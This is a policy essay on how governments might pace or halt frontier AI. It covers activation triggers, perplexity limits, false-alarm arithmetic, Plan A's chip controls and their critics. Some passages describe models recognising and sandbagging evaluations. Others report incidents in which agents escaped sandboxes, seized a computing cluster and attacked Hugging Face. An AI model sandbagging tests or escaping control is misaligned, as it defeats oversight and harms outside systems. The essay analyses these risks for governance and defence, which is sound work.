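Suppose the probability of danger in the worked example is 20 per cent, and a simple restriction would work well today but badly later. Restricting at once has an expected loss of 24. Waiting without capacity has an expected loss of at least 36, so an unprepared government should restrict now. If the government builds capacity and waits, its expected loss is 41 − 32s, where s is the probability that a warning comes in time. If s is 0.7, the expected loss is about 19, and the government is right to wait. But if its leaders believe s is 0.7 when it is 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is about 31, and they would have done better to restrict at once.

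Winter and Bullock, whose plan delays the decision on whether to restrict AI, advise people who favour stricter rules to support the preparations and keep campaigning for more. That advice is sound if legislators treat preparation and stricter rules as separate questions, but it could backfire if they pass a law on testing and reporting, tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and turn to other issues.

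During the pandemic, some leaders had powers and did too little with them. Bjørnskov and Voigt discuss the work of two legal scholars, David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele, who call this "executive underreach" and apply the term to Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Donald Trump in the United States. These cases show that leaders may leave a power unused in a real emergency, but not that having the power made them complacent.

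Elections can also delay action. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that governments in 79 countries were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike the declarations. If AI officials respond to the risk of political backlash in the same way, they may be too quick to restrict a single unpopular company and too slow to halt an industry that many voters and investors depend on.

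## Rules for deciding when to escalate

A government could guard against restricting AI too hastily or too late by deciding in advance when it will use its powers. An activation rule has to specify what triggers a restriction, how strong the evidence must be, who decides, which measures come first and how they end.

### If-then commitments

Most activation rules proposed for AI are if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about when such a model will exist can still agree on what to do if it does.

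Several AI companies have written such commitments into their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the companies name in advance the AI abilities that would be intolerably risky without safeguards and explain how test results affect decisions about development and release.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) extended the idea to the whole industry. When a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. Other developers learn of the result and do the same, and work resumes only when the models meet safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause. They want a very high threshold because pausing is intrusive, but they also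 want it to catch every dangerous model, and a higher threshold will catch fewer. They also warn that an agreement among competitors to pause could break antitrust law.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful competitors continued. That may be correct, but it shows a weakness in any such promise by a single company, which has the most reason to drop the promise when keeping it is hardest and matters most. A law would bind all US developers at once, and none of them could withdraw.

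### What could trigger a restriction

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to apply, but it distinguishes poorly between frontier models. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered the leading models since GPT-4's generation. Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which companies have to report and accept tests, but not to identify which of their models is dangerous.

Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but the result depends on the test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from a new Epoch AI test, which show that AI cannot yet do so. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is a lower bar than full automation, so both findings may be right. If a law referred only to "automated AI research", a company could cite the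 first finding to argue against restrictions, and a regulator could cite the second to argue for them.

A government could also act when AI improves too fast for safeguards to keep up, even if no single ability looks dangerous. But a change in speed takes time to measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the change to April 2024, using data that ran to November 2025, 19 months later. Different measures can also conflict. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

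Incidents give the strongest evidence because the harm or escape has already happened, but this also means the evidence comes late. A company that expects a restriction after every reported incident also has a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

### Limits measured by perplexity

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in November 2026. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. It is calculated from the probability p that the model gives to each word fragment that actually comes next. The average of −ln p is called the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

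OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which means it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments of code. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, and Pachocki expects the next group of new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to pass a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

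Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took this further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair until someone specifies a number, although OpenAI has at least published the scores from which one could be chosen.

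Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. Each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare their scores. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3, with roughly the same loss, scores 149. If a rule capped only the first stage of training, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. They could also use the delay to find better training methods.

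OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models of equal perplexity and found that their abilities still grew about half as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

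Half would still be a large slowdown, which is why Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, provided that a reasonable third party applies it. They think an outsider could fairly easily build one test set for all companies, which would answer Kaplan's point about comparison. They worry more about cheating. For example, a company could train an excellent model that never produced the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

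### How many alarms are real

Even a test run honestly raises false alarms, and when real dangers are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose regulators carry out 10,000 reviews and danger is present in 200 of them, or 2 per cent. If their test catches 90 per cent of the dangers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 safe cases, it raises 180 true alarms and 490 false ones, so only 27 per cent of its alarms are real.

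A second, independent test with the same error rates changes the result a good deal, depending on how the regulator combines the two.

| Regulator acts if | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test raises an alarm | 180 | 10% | 490 | 27% |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 162 | 19% | About 25 | 87% |
| Either test raises an alarm | 198 | 1% | About 956 | 17% |

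A government should require stronger evidence before imposing a restriction with a higher cost. In the worked example on when a careful official would act, a prepared government should impose a restriction costing 20 once the probability of danger exceeds 11 per cent, and one costing 100 only above 56 per cent. A single alarm puts the probability at 27 per cent, which justifies the first restriction but not the second. Two alarms justify either. If the second test finds nothing, the probability falls to just under 4 per cent, and the government should lift whatever it imposed after the first alarm. So a regulator could hold back one model for a few weeks while another team tested it, and reserve a broad halt for dangers that both teams had found.

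The 87 per cent figure holds only if the tests are independent. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 40 per cent of double alarms would be real. Two teams that use the same questions, or the same company's logs, will probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. The best model told them apart far better than chance, though not quite as well as people did. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability or behave better than it otherwise would.

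A second test doesn't solve this problem, because the model may recognise it too. Suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise both tests and pass them. Requiring both alarms would then catch 81 of the 200 dangerous models instead of 162. Most models that set off both alarms would still be dangerous, but failing to set off both would be weak evidence of safety, since it would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

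A company might also train a model to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think regulators could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's records for signs of such training. Outsiders who can only send the model questions could not do either check, because they can't train the model or search the company's records.

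### Automatic triggers and officials' judgment

An automatic trigger works quickly and treats companies alike. Under such a rule, Commerce could not have restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without also restricting a competitor's model with the same test result. But a rule can only cover dangers its drafters thought of, and companies will design their models to avoid triggering it. Officials deciding case by case can weigh unexpected evidence, but they need time and may favour some companies.

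Regulators have less time to decide than they used to. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled humans, doubles about every 3.6 months. If a regulator tests a model for three months and then deliberates for one, companies may by then have models that can handle tasks more than twice as long. If Congress takes a year to change a threshold, the tasks may be ten times as long. Task length doesn't measure danger, but the same reasoning applies to any ability that grows this fast. The threshold has to be below the dangerous level by at least as much as the ability will grow during the decision. The slower a government decides, the wider this margin has to be, and the more safe models it will have to restrict.

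In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and other legislators behind the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California expected AI to move faster than governments. They asked companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification, but did not want the framework to replace government action.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei, who called for pacing in September, runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. No such body exists, and one that needed both US and Chinese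 agreement would probably be slower to act than either government.

A government can also combine the two approaches by having a trigger start a short restriction automatically and then requiring officials to decide whether to continue it. The restriction would take effect without a vote, as the restored UN sanctions on Iran did.

### Steps between a warning and a halt

IFP defines pacing as a conditional policy. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or making AI and society safer. IFP expects that AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. It has not proposed specific thresholds.

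In a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 per cent. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research its competitors could also use. To close another loophole, companies would agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The safety share would start at about 5 per cent and rise once the arrangement worked.

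An alternative in the same proposal would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect if AI research sped up slowly and a large effect if it sped up suddenly, so people who doubt a sudden speed-up have less reason to oppose it.

Lifland and colleagues mostly suggest that a government start with a stricter measure and move to a milder one. They would start with a temporary pause, in which companies spend all their compute on customers, because auditors can check that more easily than a split between customers and other uses. The split would replace the pause once auditors were ready. They would skip the pause if catastrophic abilities still seemed far enough away. A government without trained inspectors may therefore have to use a blunter measure than the danger requires, which is a practical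 reason to train them first.

Lifland and colleagues' preferred final step is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and a company would have to stay below roughly 1 per cent a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. They call this limit enormously high, but in their example the risk at full speed is 75 per cent. Companies could meet the limit by making AI safer as well as by slowing down. However, nobody can check such estimates against experience, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute split that applies equally to all companies is harder to abuse this way.

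### How a restriction ends

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. A president could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would last two months each and need 60 per cent of the vote the first time, 70 per cent the second and 80 per cent after that. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority can extend an emergency once and later extensions need 60 per cent.

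Requiring growing majorities suits an emergency that should end soon better than a lasting danger. That requirement lets a leader respond to an escaped AI within hours, but prevents the leader from keeping a popular restriction for years with one party's support, as Nixon kept some of his price controls. In Gan's scenario, however, safety research needs about 17 months to make the most capable model acceptable. Under Ackerman's rule, a pause of that length would need 80 per cent support for most of its last 11 months, so 21 of 100 senators could end it while the model was still dangerous. Legislators who wanted a longer restriction would do better to pass an ordinary law with its own safeguards.

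Ackerman's restriction lapses unless its supporters win another vote. Under Pachocki's proposal, and Alaga and Schuett's, a restriction continues until developers meet a safety condition. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because Ackerman's restriction would then expire while the others would stay in place. After a single alarm, the danger is probably not real, so expiry seems the better default. Once two independent tests have confirmed a danger, it is reasonable to keep the restriction until the developer shows that the model is safe, as long as that condition can be met.

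Lifting a restriction all at once is risky. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the limit were then removed, they could catch up very quickly, perhaps nearly to where they would have been without it. Regulators could instead raise the limit in stages and test the new models at each stage.

### Which rules would have fired in July 2026

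The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these triggers. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, and attacked Hugging Face and other outside services. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Rupture Brief reports that the state alleges hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for more than two days, and that OpenAI had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

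| Trigger | Would it have fired? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Almost certainly, before the incident | It would cover nearly every frontier model |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Unclear | OpenAI has not confirmed whether the models reached its "critical" tier |
| Faster progress | Depends on the index | Anthropic's tests showed a speed-up and Epoch AI's did not |
| Perplexity limit | Impossible to say | Nobody has set a limit |
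| Attack on an outside system | Yes, once someone reported it | The models attacked Hugging Face |
| Any loss of control | Yes, perhaps 80 times or more | California's allegation, if true |

The 70 and 25 per cent split is not in the table because, once in force, it would apply whatever the models did. It would have left OpenAI less compute for developing such models, but it would not have stopped the company from testing one.

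A capability test might have failed because the models escaped from a test environment. The tests meant to reveal the danger also gave the models an opportunity to cause it. A government that relies on such tests has to make sure developers run them in environments a dangerous model can't escape.

Of these triggers, an attack on an outside system fits the case best. If every loss of control stopped the whole industry, California's figure would mean dozens of halts from one company's tests. Even a rule limited to attacks on outside systems would have been triggered more than once in 2026, since Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute later reported similar but less serious incidents, according to IFP. The response would therefore need to depend on severity, with an investigation after a brief intrusion and a pause after a coordinated attack lasting days.

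An incident rule would also need to require companies to report incidents, which the California and New York laws would not have done in this case. Without that requirement, the US government might have had to wait for OpenAI or Hugging Face to report the incident voluntarily. Even with immediate notice, no legislature could have voted within two days, and an automatic order might have arrived after the attack was over. The rule could still have governed what happened next. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Altman and Brockman named no outside body to oversee such decisions. An incident rule could have barred further training of those models until outside inspectors had found out how the escape happened.

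## Where optimists and pessimists about AI agree and where they part

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the July 2026 statement on pacing without knowing whether or when anyone should slow AI down, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed believing that the world is in a deadly race and has to slow down to survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that people can support preparing even if they see too little evidence to act yet. The signatures show that people with different views can support preparation in general, but there is less agreement about the particular things a government would build.

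### The assumptions behind "Radical Optionality"

Winter and Bullock made the fullest case for this common ground in their April 2026 essay "Radical Optionality". Optimists and pessimists could each reject some of the essay's four assumptions.

The first assumption is that AI may transform society within ten years, which Winter and Bullock do not try to prove. Ramez Naam, a critic of controls on computing whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), thinks the returns to AI research diminish too steeply for AI to set off runaway progress by improving its own software. But the assumption is only that such a transformation is a real possibility, so a sceptic has to be very confident to reject it.

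Pessimists are more likely to reject the second assumption, that nobody knows what such AI will do or how best to govern it. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with anything like today's methods will end in disaster. Someone that sure of the danger wants a restriction more than better information. Maxwell Tabarrok is also confident, but he expects safety to keep improving along with capabilities, because customers want AI they can control.

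Libertarians may reject the third assumption, that governments will have to oversee AI because of its military uses. Adam Thierer, for example, wants governments to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. The comparison shows that some technologies need rules, but it is weak evidence about AI, which has far more civilian uses.

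The fourth assumption, that capable institutions take years to build, is the hardest to deny. A pessimist may accept it and still conclude that if the danger could arrive first, a crude restriction now is safer than a good one later. Winter and Bullock answer that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

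The essay also relies on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which many pessimists would not accept. Winter and Bullock concede that even a small chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, could in theory outweigh any finite benefit. But they doubt that AI's risks are more infinite than its benefits, since AI might also avert catastrophes. This argument persuades only people who think AI is about as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

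### What the signers want the capacity for

Ball has argued that AI governance should depend on private mechanisms at least as much as on laws. Winter and Bullock point out that Ball's scheme would still need a capable government office to supervise the private regulators. So even an advocate of light regulation has a reason to support funding expert government staff.

Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping AI and promised to fight any permanent pause, but thinks coordination now could help avoid unlikely disasters. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wants to start with disclosure about how companies train and use their models. Wolfe would also build the means for international coordination, but accepts that nobody may ever need them. Their colleague Micah Carroll is more alarmed and thinks governments may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

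Soares complained that the statement understates the danger by saying that a good future "is not guaranteed". By his account, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent, and others put it above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He also objected to the statement's mention of security measures, which he considers futile once AI rapidly improves itself. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz prefers Soares's wording but thinks many people would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". He is probably right, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a halt.

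### Resilience and open models

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They would rather strengthen society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it (resilience) than limit who can build or obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation). They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few organisations. But they also support transparency rules, research on risks and more technical expertise in government. Their proposals therefore overlap with much of Winter and Bullock's programme, even though Narayanan and Kapoor reject the expectation behind it that AI will soon transform society.

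Vitalik Buterin is unsure whether AI will remain an ordinary technology. He would oppose a slowdown if he were confident that it would, and would be closer to supporting one if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030. He distrusts AI companies and intellectuals who treat open models as a threat and want their own side to dominate. His proposal for weekly chip signatures reflects this, since any stop would apply to all industrial AI computing at once, without exemptions. Naam wants power spread among companies, citizens and governments, but he also favours more transparency and independent audits.

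### What Plan A would do

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which appeared in July 2026, takes preparation much further. It is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises its rules for AI chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026):

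- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell.
- Data centres register, accept inspections and protect themselves strongly against cyberattacks.
- The chips eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

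The two governments would first pause all new training runs while they negotiated, according to *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan. Training would then resume under a shared, gradually rising limit on capabilities. In the mid-2030s, when models would be about as capable as the most brilliant people, the governments would pause again and use those models to work on making superintelligence safe.

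In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5 per cent would equal about 236,000 H100s, more than twice what a frontier model needs by Barnett's figures. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for ten years, those chips could do the work of 14 billion H100s running today's algorithms. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on slowing algorithmic research, which Plan A also tries to do. In a comment on the announcement, one pessimist wanted to go further and restrict what researchers may publish. A Plan A author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

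The mutual halt lets each government cripple the other's AI industry, but only by losing its own as well. Until the chip software is ready, the governments could use cruder kill switches, or put data centres in third countries where a rival could easily destroy them. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that this vulnerability could give an advantage to whoever strikes first, or lead to an attack during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side's weapons can survive a first strike, whereas these data centres are meant to be easy to destroy.

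Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone uses the halt. In one scene, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and their presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to ban it. A Plan A author replied that even this would improve on the present, and invited better proposals. But a government will want to know the procedure before it makes its economy vulnerable to a rival.

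### Krier's criticism

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes and answers nine objections to the plan from Krier, who leads policy development on advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Krier distinguishes a government strategy, which usually leaves many options open, from a step-by-step plan for the whole economy. He thinks people learn about AI by building it, and that pausing at GPT-2, an early language model, would have left them knowing far less about safety.

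Plan A replies that its proposal gives people ten more years to experiment before superintelligence. It agrees with Krier about GPT-2, and would let AI development continue until AI is about as capable as people can control. Both sides therefore claim to be preserving options. Krier wants to keep the freedom to develop AI in many directions, while Plan A aims to keep the ability to turn back. A shared limit on capabilities takes away some of that freedom to protect the ability to turn back.

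Krier's more serious objection concerns the power Plan A would give governments, which includes taps on data-centre networks and the ability to shut down most training. He argues that the plan's checks would catch a country that broke the agreement but would not stop a government from abusing these powers. The authors answer that a US president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. They say Plan A would at least let the public see the evidence.

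The export-control order of June 2026 partly supports them, since the government took two models offline within hours and published no technical finding. But Anthropic could let the first deadline pass, and a customer could sue. A company could not refuse a remote signal that stops its chips, and a court could rule only after the halt. The remote halt would therefore give the government a new power, even if it could already issue an order for the same purpose.

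### Does Plan A need a surveillance state?

Some critics called Plan A's chip rules a "global panopticon". Alexander compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which also require makers and sellers to register and accept inspections. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and although doctors and patients find the controls a nuisance, few other people outside the industry notice them. Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

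Plan A would not require a licence for a laptop, because it estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble secretly. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

Alexander also points out that much of this supervision already exists. Banks report suspicious payments, and OpenAI staff once debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent messages. He adds that few people protested the customer checks that came with chip sales to China in January 2026. That precedent is narrower than he suggests, because Plan A would also cover American companies at home.

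His comparison is convincing for factories and data centres, but the stronger objection is about what people ask their AI systems. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A's network taps would make nearly all AI use technically readable by governments. The plan would guarantee that companies keep no record of users' requests on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It would give a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on up to 100 million, and none on up to 100 billion, a million times the number fully covered. If businesses, campaigns and families depend on AI as much as the plan predicts, the ability to read their requests would be a far more intrusive power than a database of prescriptions.

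One of Plan A's authors responded that the plan would still work with much more private use and without its post-2030 ban on new open-weight models. This concession is significant because it makes the plan's two most disputed parts optional. But governments could just as easily drop its protections. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government might ban open models and skip the requirement that companies publish their research, which the plan relies on to spread power.

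### Where agreement ends, component by component

IFP proposes five criteria for choosing what to prepare. In Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the report's authors explain that they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, and want measures that governments would not regret either way. Such a measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
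2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
4. not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries;
5. not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The last column of the table judges which of these each component would find hardest to meet.

| Component | Who supports it | Main objection | Hardest criterion |
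|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | Winter and Bullock, IFP, Plan A's authors; Naam supports transparency | Companies' secrets could leak | None, if all developers must report |
| Evaluation staff | Winter and Bullock, IFP; Narayanan and Kapoor want more government expertise | They are hard to hire | None |
| Chip registry | Barnett and Plan A's authors; IFP wants the government to track US chip sales | It would make any restriction easier, including a mistaken one | 1, because it covers harmless uses too |
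| Location checks | Plan A's authors; members of Congress who want to stop smuggling | Attackers might exploit them | 1, for the same reason |
| Remote stop | Plan A's authors; Buterin, if it stops everyone | Hackers or governments could abuse it | 5 |
| Limits on small buyers | Barnett | They burden people who pose little danger | 3 |
| Limits on new open models | Plan A's authors, though one would give them up | They concentrate control of AI | 2 and 5 |

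Optimists and pessimists broadly agree on the first two components, reports and expert staff, because both are useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. Winter and Bullock's list of measures contains none of the other five. Location checks also have wide support, but some of it comes from politicians who want to keep chips from China and have no plan to slow American companies. That support might disappear if someone proposed using the same checks in the United States.

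Seven of IFP's 23 measures are meant to extend the American lead over China, including tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage, but Chinese officials would hardly regard those measures as neutral preparation, and a worldwide halt would need their consent. Only two of the 23 measures directly concern international cooperation.

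### When someone wants to use the capacity

Buterin suggests that the two camps should agree on triggers in advance, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Both camps could accept this, because people who think the danger is exaggerated expect the triggers never to occur and worried people expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the deal, since AI has already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

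Even people who honoured it might interpret the evidence differently. Suppose three people trust the test from the earlier example on false alarms, which catches 90 per cent of dangers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe cases. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 18, but they start with different beliefs about how likely danger is.

| Probability of danger before testing | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
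|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |

In the worked example, a prepared government's threshold for acting was 11 per cent for the lighter restriction and 56 per cent for the heavier one. The person who starts at 20 per cent wants the lighter restriction before anyone runs a test. After one alarm the person who starts at 1 per cent agrees, and after two they both accept the heavier one. The person who starts at 0.1 per cent accepts only the lighter restriction, and only after two alarms. People with fairly different expectations can therefore still agree on activating a restriction if they trust the same tests and think the restriction would do similar amounts of harm. An optimist who expects AI to cure diseases soon will think delay does much more harm.

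The results of good tests could bring these people closer together, so paying for the tests does more than postpone their argument. A remote stop has no such effect. Alexander says openly that supporters of Plan A want to take reversible steps now so that governments can make decisive moves later. Anyone who opposes those moves has good reason to resist steps that mainly make them easier, even if the steps restrict nobody at first.

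Delaying the decision also suits optimists better than pessimists, because AI development continues while governments prepare. Optimists lose little by waiting, but pessimists accept a growing danger in exchange for capacity that someone else may decide not to use. That may be the best compromise pessimists can get while stricter measures cannot pass. If a serious accident made a halt politically possible, they would have much less reason to keep to it, and some of the capacity that optimists had helped to build might be used to carry out the halt.
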